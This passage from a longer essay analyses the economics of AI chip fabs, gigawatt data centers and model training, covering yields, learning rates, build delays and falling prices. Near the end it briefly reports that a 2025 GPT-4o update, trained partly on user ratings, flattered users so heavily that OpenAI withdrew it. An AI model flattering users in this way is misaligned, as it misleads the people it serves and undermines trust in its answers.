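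The most expensive machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML sold 44 for €8.3 billion in 2024, or about €190 million each. A newer type, High-NA, can print even finer patterns. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows that High-NA sales rose by about €0.7 billion as the number sold rose from two to four, which implies roughly €350 million each. Intel already uses High-NA machines for some layers of a processor. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when it expects the technology to be cheap enough for mass production.

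Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. IBS's estimates imply slower growth. Costs rose 40% between the 3-nanometer generation, which entered production in 2022, and the 2-nanometer generation, which entered production in 2025. At that rate, they double about every six years. But IBS compares fabs with the same wafer capacity, so the cost of a leading fab may grow faster if companies also build larger ones.

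### How many AI chips one fab makes

The yearly output of a fab of the size IBS describes is easy to estimate if it makes only large AI chips:

1. At 50,000 wafers a month, it processes 600,000 wafers a year.
2. The main die of the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has an area of 814 square millimeters, according to SemiAnalysis. About 60 fit on a wafer, which makes 36 million a year.
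3. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, gives a typical yield (the share of dies that work) of 50% to 85% for advanced processes. That leaves 18 million to 31 million.
4. Packaging, which joins the die to its memory, ruins perhaps another 1% to 5%.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use two large dies, so the same fab could make only about 9 million to 15 million of those.

If the owner spreads the fab's $28 billion cost over five years, it adds only about $180 to $310 to the cost of each working die, compared with the price of about $26,000 at which Nvidia sold H100s in 2025.

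AI chips have so far needed little of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10% of TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometer capacity for AI chips in 2025. That is roughly 345,000 wafers by Epoch's counts, so one fab of this size could have made all the main dies for the four companies' AI chips.

### Yield learning

Fabs give engineers unusually good conditions for learning by repetition. In a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month, they can test a change on thousands of wafers within weeks. When dies fail, engineers trace the defect to one of hundreds of steps, adjust that step and check later wafers for the same fault.

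The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Large AI dies benefit most from a cleaner process because each one has more area in which a defect can land.

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
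|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 85% |

Moving from 0.1 to 0.02 defects cuts the silicon cost of a large die by almost half. Further reductions save little because yield can't exceed 100%. The next generation then starts with new defects. Some of this learning comes from research rather than production. TSMC's test memory circuits for its 1.4-nanometer process already yield close to 90%, two years before mass production begins.

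The same model helps explain why designers divide chips into modules. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a 4 cm² die has a yield of 67%. If engineers test these dies and join two good ones, they need a third less silicon than for one working 8 cm² die. The saving depends on reliable packaging, since a failed package can ruin every die in it.

Manufacturers have also learned to raise yields in packaging. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports yields above 98% for CoWoS, TSMC's method of placing processors and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. A newer version for Blackwell chips started with lower yields. According to Epoch AI, a design change to one mask (a stencil for printing circuits) solved the problem by late 2024, so practice alone did not produce that improvement.

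### Miniaturization and the cost of a transistor

Higher yields make a given chip cheaper, and miniaturization fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, on the same area of silicon. Live in the Future compiled estimates of wafer prices and transistor densities. Its wafer prices are rough, but the changes over two decades are much larger than any plausible error.

| Generation | First year of production | Price of a wafer | Transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
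|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometers | 2004 | $2,000 | 2.5 million | $11.30 |
| 28 nanometers | 2011 | $3,000 | 15 million | $2.77 |
| 7 nanometers | 2018 | $10,000 | 91 million | $1.55 |
| 3 nanometers | 2022 | $20,000 | 292 million | $0.97 |

From 2004 to 2022, the price of a wafer rose tenfold while the number of transistors on it rose about 117-fold. Chipmakers therefore did not make silicon cheaper by processing more of it. A forecaster would find negative learning in the cost per square millimeter but rapid progress in the cost per transistor.

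Even the price per transistor has fallen more slowly than people might expect. It dropped by about 18% a year from 2004 to 2011 and 9% a year from 2011 to 2022, without adjusting for inflation. Solar panels got about 11% cheaper each year from 2001 to 2012, after adjusting for inflation.

Whether transistors are still getting cheaper depends on the price of a wafer, which is unpublished. Some reports put a 2-nanometer wafer at $30,000, or 50% more than a 3-nanometer one, while TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) puts the increase at 10–20%. Estimates of the density gain also differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts it at about 15% on average, while Live in the Future's figures imply 23%.

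| Price of a 2-nanometer wafer | Change in price per transistor if density rose 15% | Change if density rose 23% |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | −4% | −10% |
| $24,000 | +4% | −2% |
| $30,000 | +30% | +22% |

At the lower prices, the price per transistor has roughly stopped falling, and at the highest it has risen sharply. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so these prices may reflect its bargaining power as much as its costs. IBS estimates that the fab investment needed for each transistor of yearly output rose by 14% to 22% between the 3- and 2-nanometer generations.

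TSMC expects its 1.4-nanometer process to increase transistor density by nearly 20%. If the wafer price rises by more than that, transistors will again become more expensive.

### AI performance per dollar

AI chips have improved much faster than the price of a transistor has. Epoch AI found that average performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

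The gains came mostly from new models rather than from making more of the same one. Epoch AI's figures imply that cumulative sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 doubled about six times from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Their price fell by only about 20% after inflation, or less than 4% per doubling. Nvidia's costs may have fallen faster, since it had little reason to cut prices while buyers wanted more chips than it could supply.

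Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. The P100 was made on a 16-nanometer process, and the GB300 is made on a version of the 5-nanometer process. By Live in the Future's estimates, transistor density rose about sixfold, which accounts for around a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from more silicon per chip, faster operation, and circuits specialized for the multiplications that AI models need. Advanced packaging helped by joining two large dies and placing more memory beside them.

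Epoch AI's sales figures also allow a rough estimate of the learning rate. Multiplying each quarter's spending by its performance per dollar gives the total performance sold. The cumulative total since the start of 2023 rose about 17-fold between the end of that year and the end of 2025, or about two doublings a year. The cost of a given amount of performance fell by 33% a year, so

(1 − learning rate)² ≈ 0.67, which gives a learning rate of about 18%

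Measuring production by inflation-adjusted spending gives a learning rate of about 22%. Both estimates are close to the learning rate of solar panels. AI chips therefore seem to improve quickly because cumulative production doubles often, not because each doubling lowers the cost by an unusually large amount.

This estimate covers only three years, and it depends on prices and theoretical peak performance. Like other learning rates, it can't show that production caused the improvement.

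### Why expensive fabs have not slowed progress

One explanation is that the product's unit size matters and the factory's does not. An AI chip draws about a kilowatt, and Sweerts and colleagues' line predicts a learning rate of 18% or 19% for an energy technology of that size. The match with the estimate for AI chips is partly luck, since the line has a margin of 17 percentage points on either side. But there is a good reason to focus on the product, which is that buyers can use millions of chips. That volume lets a fab spread its cost over many units and gives engineers many wafers on which to test changes. If this is right, solar panels should also improve quickly even when only very large factories can make them cheaply, and they have improved quickly.

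Small unit size does not explain why chips have improved more than most other small products. AI chips have also become several times as expensive while improving, and TSMC now mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once.

A fab may also be less lumpy than its price suggests, because it contains many similar tools and can be built in phases. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC built or converted nine phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. TSMC also reuses 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips. Small and large fabs have similar costs per wafer, which fits this explanation. Under the 0.6 rule, a fab making 15,000 wafers a month would cost about 60% more per wafer than one making 50,000.

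However, repetition inside fabs has not stopped them from costing more with each generation, although the newer ones also do a harder job. By the same explanation, solar panel factories should be easier to expand, and their equipment costs more likely to fall, because they can add production lines without such expensive lithography machines.

Fast-growing demand is another likely reason. At $22,000 to $30,000 per wafer, a 2-nanometer fab running at a full 50,000 wafers a month would bring in $13 billion to $18 billion a year, enough to justify a $28 billion investment if the orders last. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026 and expects revenue to grow by more than 40%. Demand helps explain why production doubles so quickly, but it is also partly a result of progress, because better chips create demand. This implies that solar panel costs would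 fall more slowly each year once sales stopped growing quickly, even at the same learning rate.

Chips have a physical advantage that changing the size of a factory or product can't reproduce. A smaller transistor can still do the job of a larger one, usually with less energy. Solar panels must cover a large area to collect sunlight, and their efficiency has a physical limit, so a panel 100 times smaller can't produce the same power. If miniaturization is the main reason for progress in chips, solar panels are a better guide than chips to how far mass production alone can lower costs.

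Miniaturization is the best explanation for most of the fall in transistor prices since 2004, because silicon became more expensive per square millimeter. It explains less of the recent progress in AI chips. Nvidia's GB300 offers more than twice the H100's performance per dollar, although both use versions of the 5-nanometer process. Small unit size and high demand help explain how chipmakers could afford the fabs that made miniaturization possible, but other small products with growing markets have not improved as much.

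### Do a few fabs and suppliers limit the spread of AI chips?

The scarcest component limits the supply of AI chips, much as the slowest-improving part limits a whole technology in McNerney and colleagues' model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four large American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC roughly doubled that capacity in 2025, and their share fell to around 85%.

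High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor, then became the tightest constraint. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025, partly because newer chips carry more memory.

Packaging is still a problem. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda) cites a forecast that the gap between supply and demand for CoWoS packaging would shrink from 20% to 10% during 2026. But Wei told investors in July that packaging was still limiting his customers' growth, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both advanced wafers and packaging in September.

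Scarcity limits how many chips people can buy more than it raises the cost of making each one. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200 cost about $3,480. A 20% increase in those costs would add only about $700 to the cost of a chip that sold for around $26,000. The large gap between cost and price suggests that Nvidia could sell many more chips at lower prices if its suppliers could make them, although its strong market position also keeps prices high.

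So far, designers have also been able to get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers for existing wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that AI's use of TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers slightly more than doubled in 2025, while total production of these wafers rose by about half. If both kept growing at those rates, AI would use all of this capacity in about seven years. If total production grew by only 20% a year, that would take about four years. After that, AI chip production could grow no faster than the wafer supply unless each chip needed less silicon.

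There may be little spare capacity before then. S&P Global (2026) puts the utilization of TSMC's fabs at 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026. ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025, four more than in 2024, although upgrades let existing machines process more wafers.

A few large factories and suppliers are already slowing the spread of AI chips, but growth is still rapid. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

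Fabs respond slowly to demand because their owners must commit money years before they know how much customers will buy. Wei joked that every customer tells him the truth about its future demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore checks how quickly its customers' data centers are going up, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. Based on the construction and start-up times Wei gives, a fab begun in late 2026 would reach mass production between late 2029 and late 2031.

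## AI data centers: repeated parts in gigawatt sites

AI chips need a building with enough power and cooling before they can be used. The largest AI data centers now need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and they cost more to build than the reactor does. But they are built more like solar farms, because builders repeat the same buildings and can open them a few at a time. A data center resembles a reactor mainly in the parts that the whole site shares, especially its power supply, and when all its chips train one model together.

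Epoch AI's public database covered 99 of these sites in late November 2026. Together they had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity available to computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers count the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, estimate how much computing equipment they could cool, and compare the result with permits and company statements. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The sites hold roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

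The database treats neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, so a data center can grow by gaining buildings. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has 18.

### Cost and growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The latest version gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction and land. The apparent 14% drop in a year is probably only a change of units. Epoch AI estimates that IT power is 1.14 times server power, and dividing the original figures by 1.14 gives almost exactly the new ones.

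Construction alone costs about as much per gigawatt as the original budget for the small reactors at Darlington. The hardware costs twice as much as construction and needs replacing sooner. Epoch AI therefore counts 24% of the cost of servers and networks as a yearly cost, but only 13% of the cost of the facility. At those rates, the hardware, which is the most granular part of the site, makes up about 80% of the yearly capital cost.

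The computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a 3.3-fold increase per year, although simulations of the errors in the data gave a range of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubled every ten months. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in computing therefore came from larger sites and the rest from chips that do more computing per watt.

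The largest AI data center is currently Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has 1,246 megawatts of IT power. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns it. In June, Epoch AI expected no other site to be much larger until the second half of 2027.

### Build times and missed dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when several sites would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling. The table compares three of those forecasts with later estimates from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The last two columns assume Epoch AI's usual overhead for cooling.

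| Site | Work began | First capacity | Forecast for one gigawatt | Reached one gigawatt | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (398 megawatts) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (239 megawatts) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 1.3 years |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (103 megawatts) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 2.4 years |

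All three were two to four months late. Epoch AI's dates can easily be off by three months, so some of the delay may be error, but it would be suspicious for all three errors to go the same way. The delays are also large relative to the forecasts, which looked only two to eight months ahead.

Companies have missed their own dates too. Data Center Dynamics reported that Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, expected to power up the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and finish all eight by mid-2026. The first racks of chips arrived in June 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that one of the two buildings was not fully running until September and the other until December. The last two of the eight opened around the start of November 2026. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* quoted Microsoft as expecting to open the first phase of its Fairwater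 site in Wisconsin in 2025, but it opened in April 2026.

Announced capacity can also exceed what has been built. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims that it had reached a gigawatt.

These delays are short compared with those of nuclear plants, which also usually take much longer to build. But Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started and they have a good chance of completion, so the comparison leaves out many failed plans. SynMax, a data vendor, counted nearly 600 projects that were supposed to open in 2026, totaling over 30 gigawatts. It now expects about 200 of them to open, totaling around 10 gigawatts.

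### Abilene taken apart

OpenAI uses the Abilene site, and Oracle owns the chips. Each of its eight buildings has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 50,000 Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The first two buildings have four data halls each. If the other six have the same layout, each hall has about 12,500 chips and 26 megawatts of IT power.

| Part | Number at Abilene | Repeated? | Can builders add it in stages? | What waits if it is late? |
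|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | about 400,000 | Yes | Yes | Only the work planned for it |
| Rack of 72 chips | about 5,600 | Yes | Yes | Its own chips |
| Data hall | 32 | Yes | Yes | Its own racks |
| Building | 8 | Yes | Yes | Its own halls |
| Cooling | Rows of chillers beside each building | Yes | Yes, with each building | Its own building |
| Substation | 2 | Barely | In two large steps | Every building it supplies |
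| Grid connection | 1 | No | Partly, if the grid can supply more power later | Potentially the whole site |

Parts lower in the table are fewer and harder to divide, and a delay in one affects more of the site. A late substation can leave hundreds of thousands of chips idle, compared with 72 for a late rack.

Abilene's construction record fits this pattern. A 200-megawatt substation was ready before the first two buildings opened, but a second, one-gigawatt substation was still unfinished in January 2026. Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment by then, yet it did not open until about May. The unfinished substation may have delayed it, although crews were also still working on the building. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes how power infrastructure also lags behind the quick installation of standard racks at SpaceXAI's sites. On-site gas turbines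 reduced Abilene's dependence on the grid.

### Opening hall by hall

A data center can start work as soon as one hall has chips, cooling and power, whereas a reactor that is 95% complete produces no electricity. Assuming they ran at full capacity, the first six buildings at Abilene had already done as much work by the time the last two opened as the complete site could do in nearly five months.

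Staged construction also lets a company redesign later phases. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin to consider how "recent changes in technology" might affect the design, as Data Center Dynamics reported, while work on the first phase continued. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* shows that the first building opened while crews were regrading the land for a new nine-building layout. Epoch AI first expected the whole site to be complete in September 2027 but now expects May 2028. The redesign probably contributed to the delay, but Microsoft did not have to tear out finished work, which reactor builders often had to do when the rules changed.

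Companies can also stop building before a site reaches its planned size. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. A gigawatt data center is closer to a solar farm than to a reactor in this respect, since the buyer could have stopped at a smaller size.

However, the capacity added by each building varies widely. New Carlisle's first seven buildings average 57 megawatts each, while Fairwater's first building has 369 megawatts and took 33 months to open. The nine buildings in Microsoft's new layout average about 170 megawatts.

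### What makes a site act as one unit

A site is least divisible when all its chips train one model. In the usual method, training repeats three steps:

1. Each group of chips processes a different batch of data and calculates how the model should change.
2. The groups exchange their results and average them.
3. Every group updates its copy of the model and starts on the next batch.

No group of chips can move on until the slowest group has finished, and one failed chip can stop them all. If each of Abilene's 400,000 chips failed once every ten years on average, one would fail about every 13 minutes. Engineers keep spare machines and save the model often, so that when a chip fails they lose minutes of work instead of the whole run.

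The groups also need very fast connections. RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* describes a plan to put all eight buildings on one network. But owners don't have to use a site this way. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, and chips that answer users' questions can work in small, separate groups.

The buildings on a site share power equipment, whatever their chips are computing. If the main substation fails, every building that depends on it has to switch to backup power or shut down.

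Permits have a weaker effect. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that one large site needs approval in only one place, while five smaller sites need it in five. This favors large sites, but it also lets one local government block a lot of capacity. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI and its partners are planning a site, has banned future data centers. Companies can also seek approval in stages. Crusoe applied for an air permit for Abilene's first two buildings, and New Carlisle's next 14 buildings have a separate application from May 2026.

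### Training across several sites

Companies that train one model across several sites need less power at each site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training at many sites under one company's control from training by many independent contributors. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an example of the first kind. Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. xAI, by contrast, trained Grok 3 at a single site.

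The main technical obstacle is the amount of data the sites have to exchange. If each exchange involves a trillion two-byte numbers, or 2 terabytes, a dedicated link that carries 10 terabits a second could send it in 1.6 seconds. A home connection would take about three days at 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI considers a typical upload speed. Distance matters much less, because a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through a cable. Engineers can compress the data or exchange it less often, but this may make training less effective.

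A company that owns both sites can pay for a fast link between them, which gives it a large advantage over volunteers on the internet. Epoch AI found that training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work at the scale of the leading models. But the groups that do it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

Microsoft is designing its Fairwater sites to work together, and Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* calls them a blueprint for distributed supercomputing. But Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that linking several campuses into one training cluster was uncommon and that nobody had demonstrated it at the largest scale. GPT-4.5, one of the leading models when OpenAI released it in early 2025, seems to conflict with this. The likely explanation is that the largest scale has grown a great deal since then.

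Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, and concludes that it is feasible. Splitting a cluster this way makes the largest indivisible piece smaller, but each site would still average more than 800 megawatts, about as much IT power as Abilene. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they rely on this approach, because a single site is simpler to run and has fewer connections that can fail.

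That preference may soon be hard to maintain. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later would need chips equivalent to about 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100s. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million. In June, Epoch AI projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would be the first to exceed 2.5 million, in November 2027. If it opens a few months late, as other sites have, a company keeping up with the trend would have to link several sites or train for longer.

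### Has repetition made construction faster or cheaper?

Flyvbjerg's case for repeated, modular construction suggests that the eighth building should go up more easily than the first. One of Abilene's contractors makes a similar argument in Building Design+Construction's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry*. Crews broke ground ten weeks after the first design meeting and handed over the first halls within 11 months. A factory made more than 600 wall panels in about two months, and installation work that might normally take eight weeks took as little as seven days. These figures are good evidence that prefabrication is faster than ordinary construction, but they don't show that later buildings went up faster than earlier ones, and the contractor has an interest in making the project look good.

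Epoch AI's dates don't clearly show that later buildings were finished faster. At New Carlisle, going from a finished roof to a working building took about seven months for Building 11, six for Building 16 and nine for Buildings 17 and 18. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 seem to have taken about 16 months from land clearing, the same as Building 1. But Epoch AI often estimates an opening date by assuming that a building will take as long as earlier ones did, which would hide any learning. Dates that companies have confirmed are more useful, but there are still few of them.

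SpaceXAI built its first Memphis data center and the first phase of its second at about the same rate, then expanded the second almost three times as fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work on the older site to April 2024. The site had 139 megawatts running by early September, or about 32 megawatts per month of construction. Colossus 2 took nearly eight months to open its first 239 megawatts, or about 31 a month, and added some 700 megawatts in the next eight months. Practice may have helped, but so could more money and larger crews. Both sites also saved time by using existing buildings.

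There is even less evidence about cost. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever its opening date, so its estimates can't be used to calculate a learning rate for construction. They do include savings from better chips. Fairwater's nine later buildings should provide the computing power of one H100 for about $16,000, compared with $31,000 in the first building, entirely because Epoch AI expects newer chips to do more with each watt.

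Several factors are raising construction costs. Liquid cooling, which the densest racks need, adds 7% to 10% to the cost of a facility. Epoch AI expects on-site gas plants and cooling systems that reuse their water to make the Stargate sites more expensive, though probably quicker to build. Abilene needed up to 9,500 workers at once, and many similar sites are competing for electricians and electrical equipment. Rising wages and equipment prices can hide most of the savings from learning. If a builder had a learning rate of 10% and doubled its cumulative capacity every year, its costs would fall 10% a year at constant prices, but only about 3% if wages and equipment prices rose 8% a year.

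Even rapid learning in construction would have a limited effect on a site's total cost, because hardware costs much more than construction. At a learning rate of 10%, three doublings would make construction 27% cheaper but the whole site only 9% cheaper.

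## AI models: expensive training runs and cheap copies

Companies train and run AI models in data centers. A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models, can occupy a large data center for months. In the main stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text as software adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it. The training run produces a file of weights that the owner can copy in minutes.

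### What counts as one unit

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, but data center costs give a rough idea. Epoch AI's figures imply that the servers, networks and buildings of a gigawatt site cost about $7.8 billion a year. A run that used the whole site for three months would therefore cost about $2 billion, plus perhaps $150 million for electricity. This estimate excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

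Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That budget also has to cover research and serving customers, so Anthropic could not afford many $2 billion training runs at once.

Such runs are also rare. If five companies each start one or two a year, the world total is five to ten, about the number of large reactors that start up in a typical year.

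| Unit | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Three-month training run on a gigawatt site | $2 billion |
| Server that can run a trillion-weight model for many users | several hundred thousand dollars |
| Training run for a very small chatbot | $100 |
| Stored copy of a trillion-weight model | tens of dollars |
| Answer to a short question | a fraction of a cent |

In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that trains a chatbot in about four hours for $100. Small models and copies are therefore granular, but frontier training runs are lumpy. A training run is more divisible than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because a company that stops a run early still has a working, though weaker, model.

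Storing a copy of a model costs almost nothing, but running one costs more. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model needs a terabyte of memory, more than any single AI chip has. The supply of chips therefore limits how many copies can run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

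An AI company can spread the cost of training a model over many copies, much as a chipmaker spreads the cost of a fab over millions of chips. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A $2 billion training run adds $2 to the cost of each million tokens if the model's copies process a quadrillion tokens in total, and 20 cents if they process ten quadrillion.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

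Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games. That cost fell by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, in less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest when a level of ability is new, by 66% per quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

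Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the list prices of all models on sale, not only the cheapest, and found a much slower decline.

| What stays the same | Fall in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, using the cheapest model that reaches it | 92% | Roodman and Bye |
| Capability, across all models on sale | about 40% per token | Zhu |
| The model itself | 7% per token | Zhu |

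All three figures could be right, because a company that switches to the cheapest adequate model for a fixed task saves the most, while one that stays with the same model saves very little. Zhu's estimate of a 40% decline has a 95% range of about 10% to 59%. Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, as new models entered the market. Prices did not fall from January to July 2026.

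Zhu did not find clear evidence that the price of a completed task had fallen. That price is closer to what many buyers care about than the price per token, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. But Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier of cheapest models, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that prices may have fallen partly because AI companies sell at a loss. That could help explain the latest prices, but it can't explain most of the trend. A 13-fold fall each year compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years, while a switch from charging full cost to charging a tenth of it would account for only a tenfold drop.

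Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has become cheaper about six times as fast as computing, measured on a logarithmic scale, so cheaper chips account for only about a sixth of the decline. Most of the rest probably came from better models, more efficient software and competition.

These prices are hard to turn into a learning rate. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports rapid growth in use. If cumulative use grew 25-fold in a year, or about 4.6 doublings, a 13-fold fall in price would imply a learning rate of 42%. Zhu's 40% fall would imply only 10%. Depending on the price index, AI models can therefore appear to have a much higher learning rate than solar panels or a much lower one.

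### How fast people have adopted AI

Adoption figures depend on what researchers count. In a survey from late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Only 23% of workers had used it for their jobs in the previous week, and 9% used it every workday. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, overall adoption was faster than for personal computers or the internet, but adoption at work was only about as fast as for personal computers.

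By August 2025, the same researchers estimated that overall use had reached about 55%. The share of American adults who use generative AI at all probably rose from 1% to 50% in under three years, but the share who use it every workday was still far below 50% in late 2024. Regular use is still growing, and Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

Small units help explain the speed, since people could try a chatbot for free and stop whenever they liked. It also helped that most of them already had a phone or computer with an internet connection, whereas early internet users often had to buy a computer first. The comparison therefore overstates AI's own advantage, because AI spread using infrastructure that took decades to build.

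### Where the repetition happens

A company that starts one or two frontier training runs a year gets little practice at them, so it has to learn mostly from smaller, more frequent work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models or to serving users.

Small experiments are cheap because the computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the amount of data. A model with a hundredth of the weights and a hundredth of the data takes a ten-thousandth of the computing. A company could run 10,000 such experiments at $200,000 each for the price of one $2 billion run.

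These experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models. OpenAI tested this with GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It accurately forecast GPT-4's final error at predicting text by using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. Individual abilities were harder to forecast. For example, models had been getting worse as they got larger on a test of judging decisions by what people knew at the time, but GPT-4 did very well.

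Conclusions drawn from small runs can also be wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded from such runs that a company with ten times as much computing should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, which meant that companies had spent those two years training models that were too large for their data. They checked the finding by training a model with 70 billion weights on over four times as much data as one with 280 billion weights, using about the same computing. The smaller model performed better.

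The opposite mistake is to dismiss an idea because it helps little in a small test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that the major improvements from 2012 to 2023 that they tested at small scale accounted for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency. An earlier estimate put the total gain over that period at 22,000-fold. They attribute much of the gap to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing used.

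Small training runs seem to predict a large model's average error well if the method stays the same, but they are less reliable for choosing between methods or forecasting a particular ability. Companies still need large runs for those two purposes, and they can do only a few.

Work after pretraining gives AI companies more chances to learn, because they can try many updates for the price of one pretraining run. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million in rented chip time. It spent only about $300,000 more to turn V3 into R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, and released R1 less than a month after V3.

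DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train six smaller models, a method called distillation. Distillation partly explains how small models can improve so quickly, since their developers benefit from expensive training runs without having to repeat them. Martindale reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of the best ones at a sixth of the cost. But if frontier runs stopped, distillation would probably bring smaller gains over time, because the small models would have no better model to learn from.

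Companies also learn from how people use their models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Because a company can replace every copy of a model almost at once, a mistake in an update can spread just as quickly.

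### Are the parts the weights or the training recipe?

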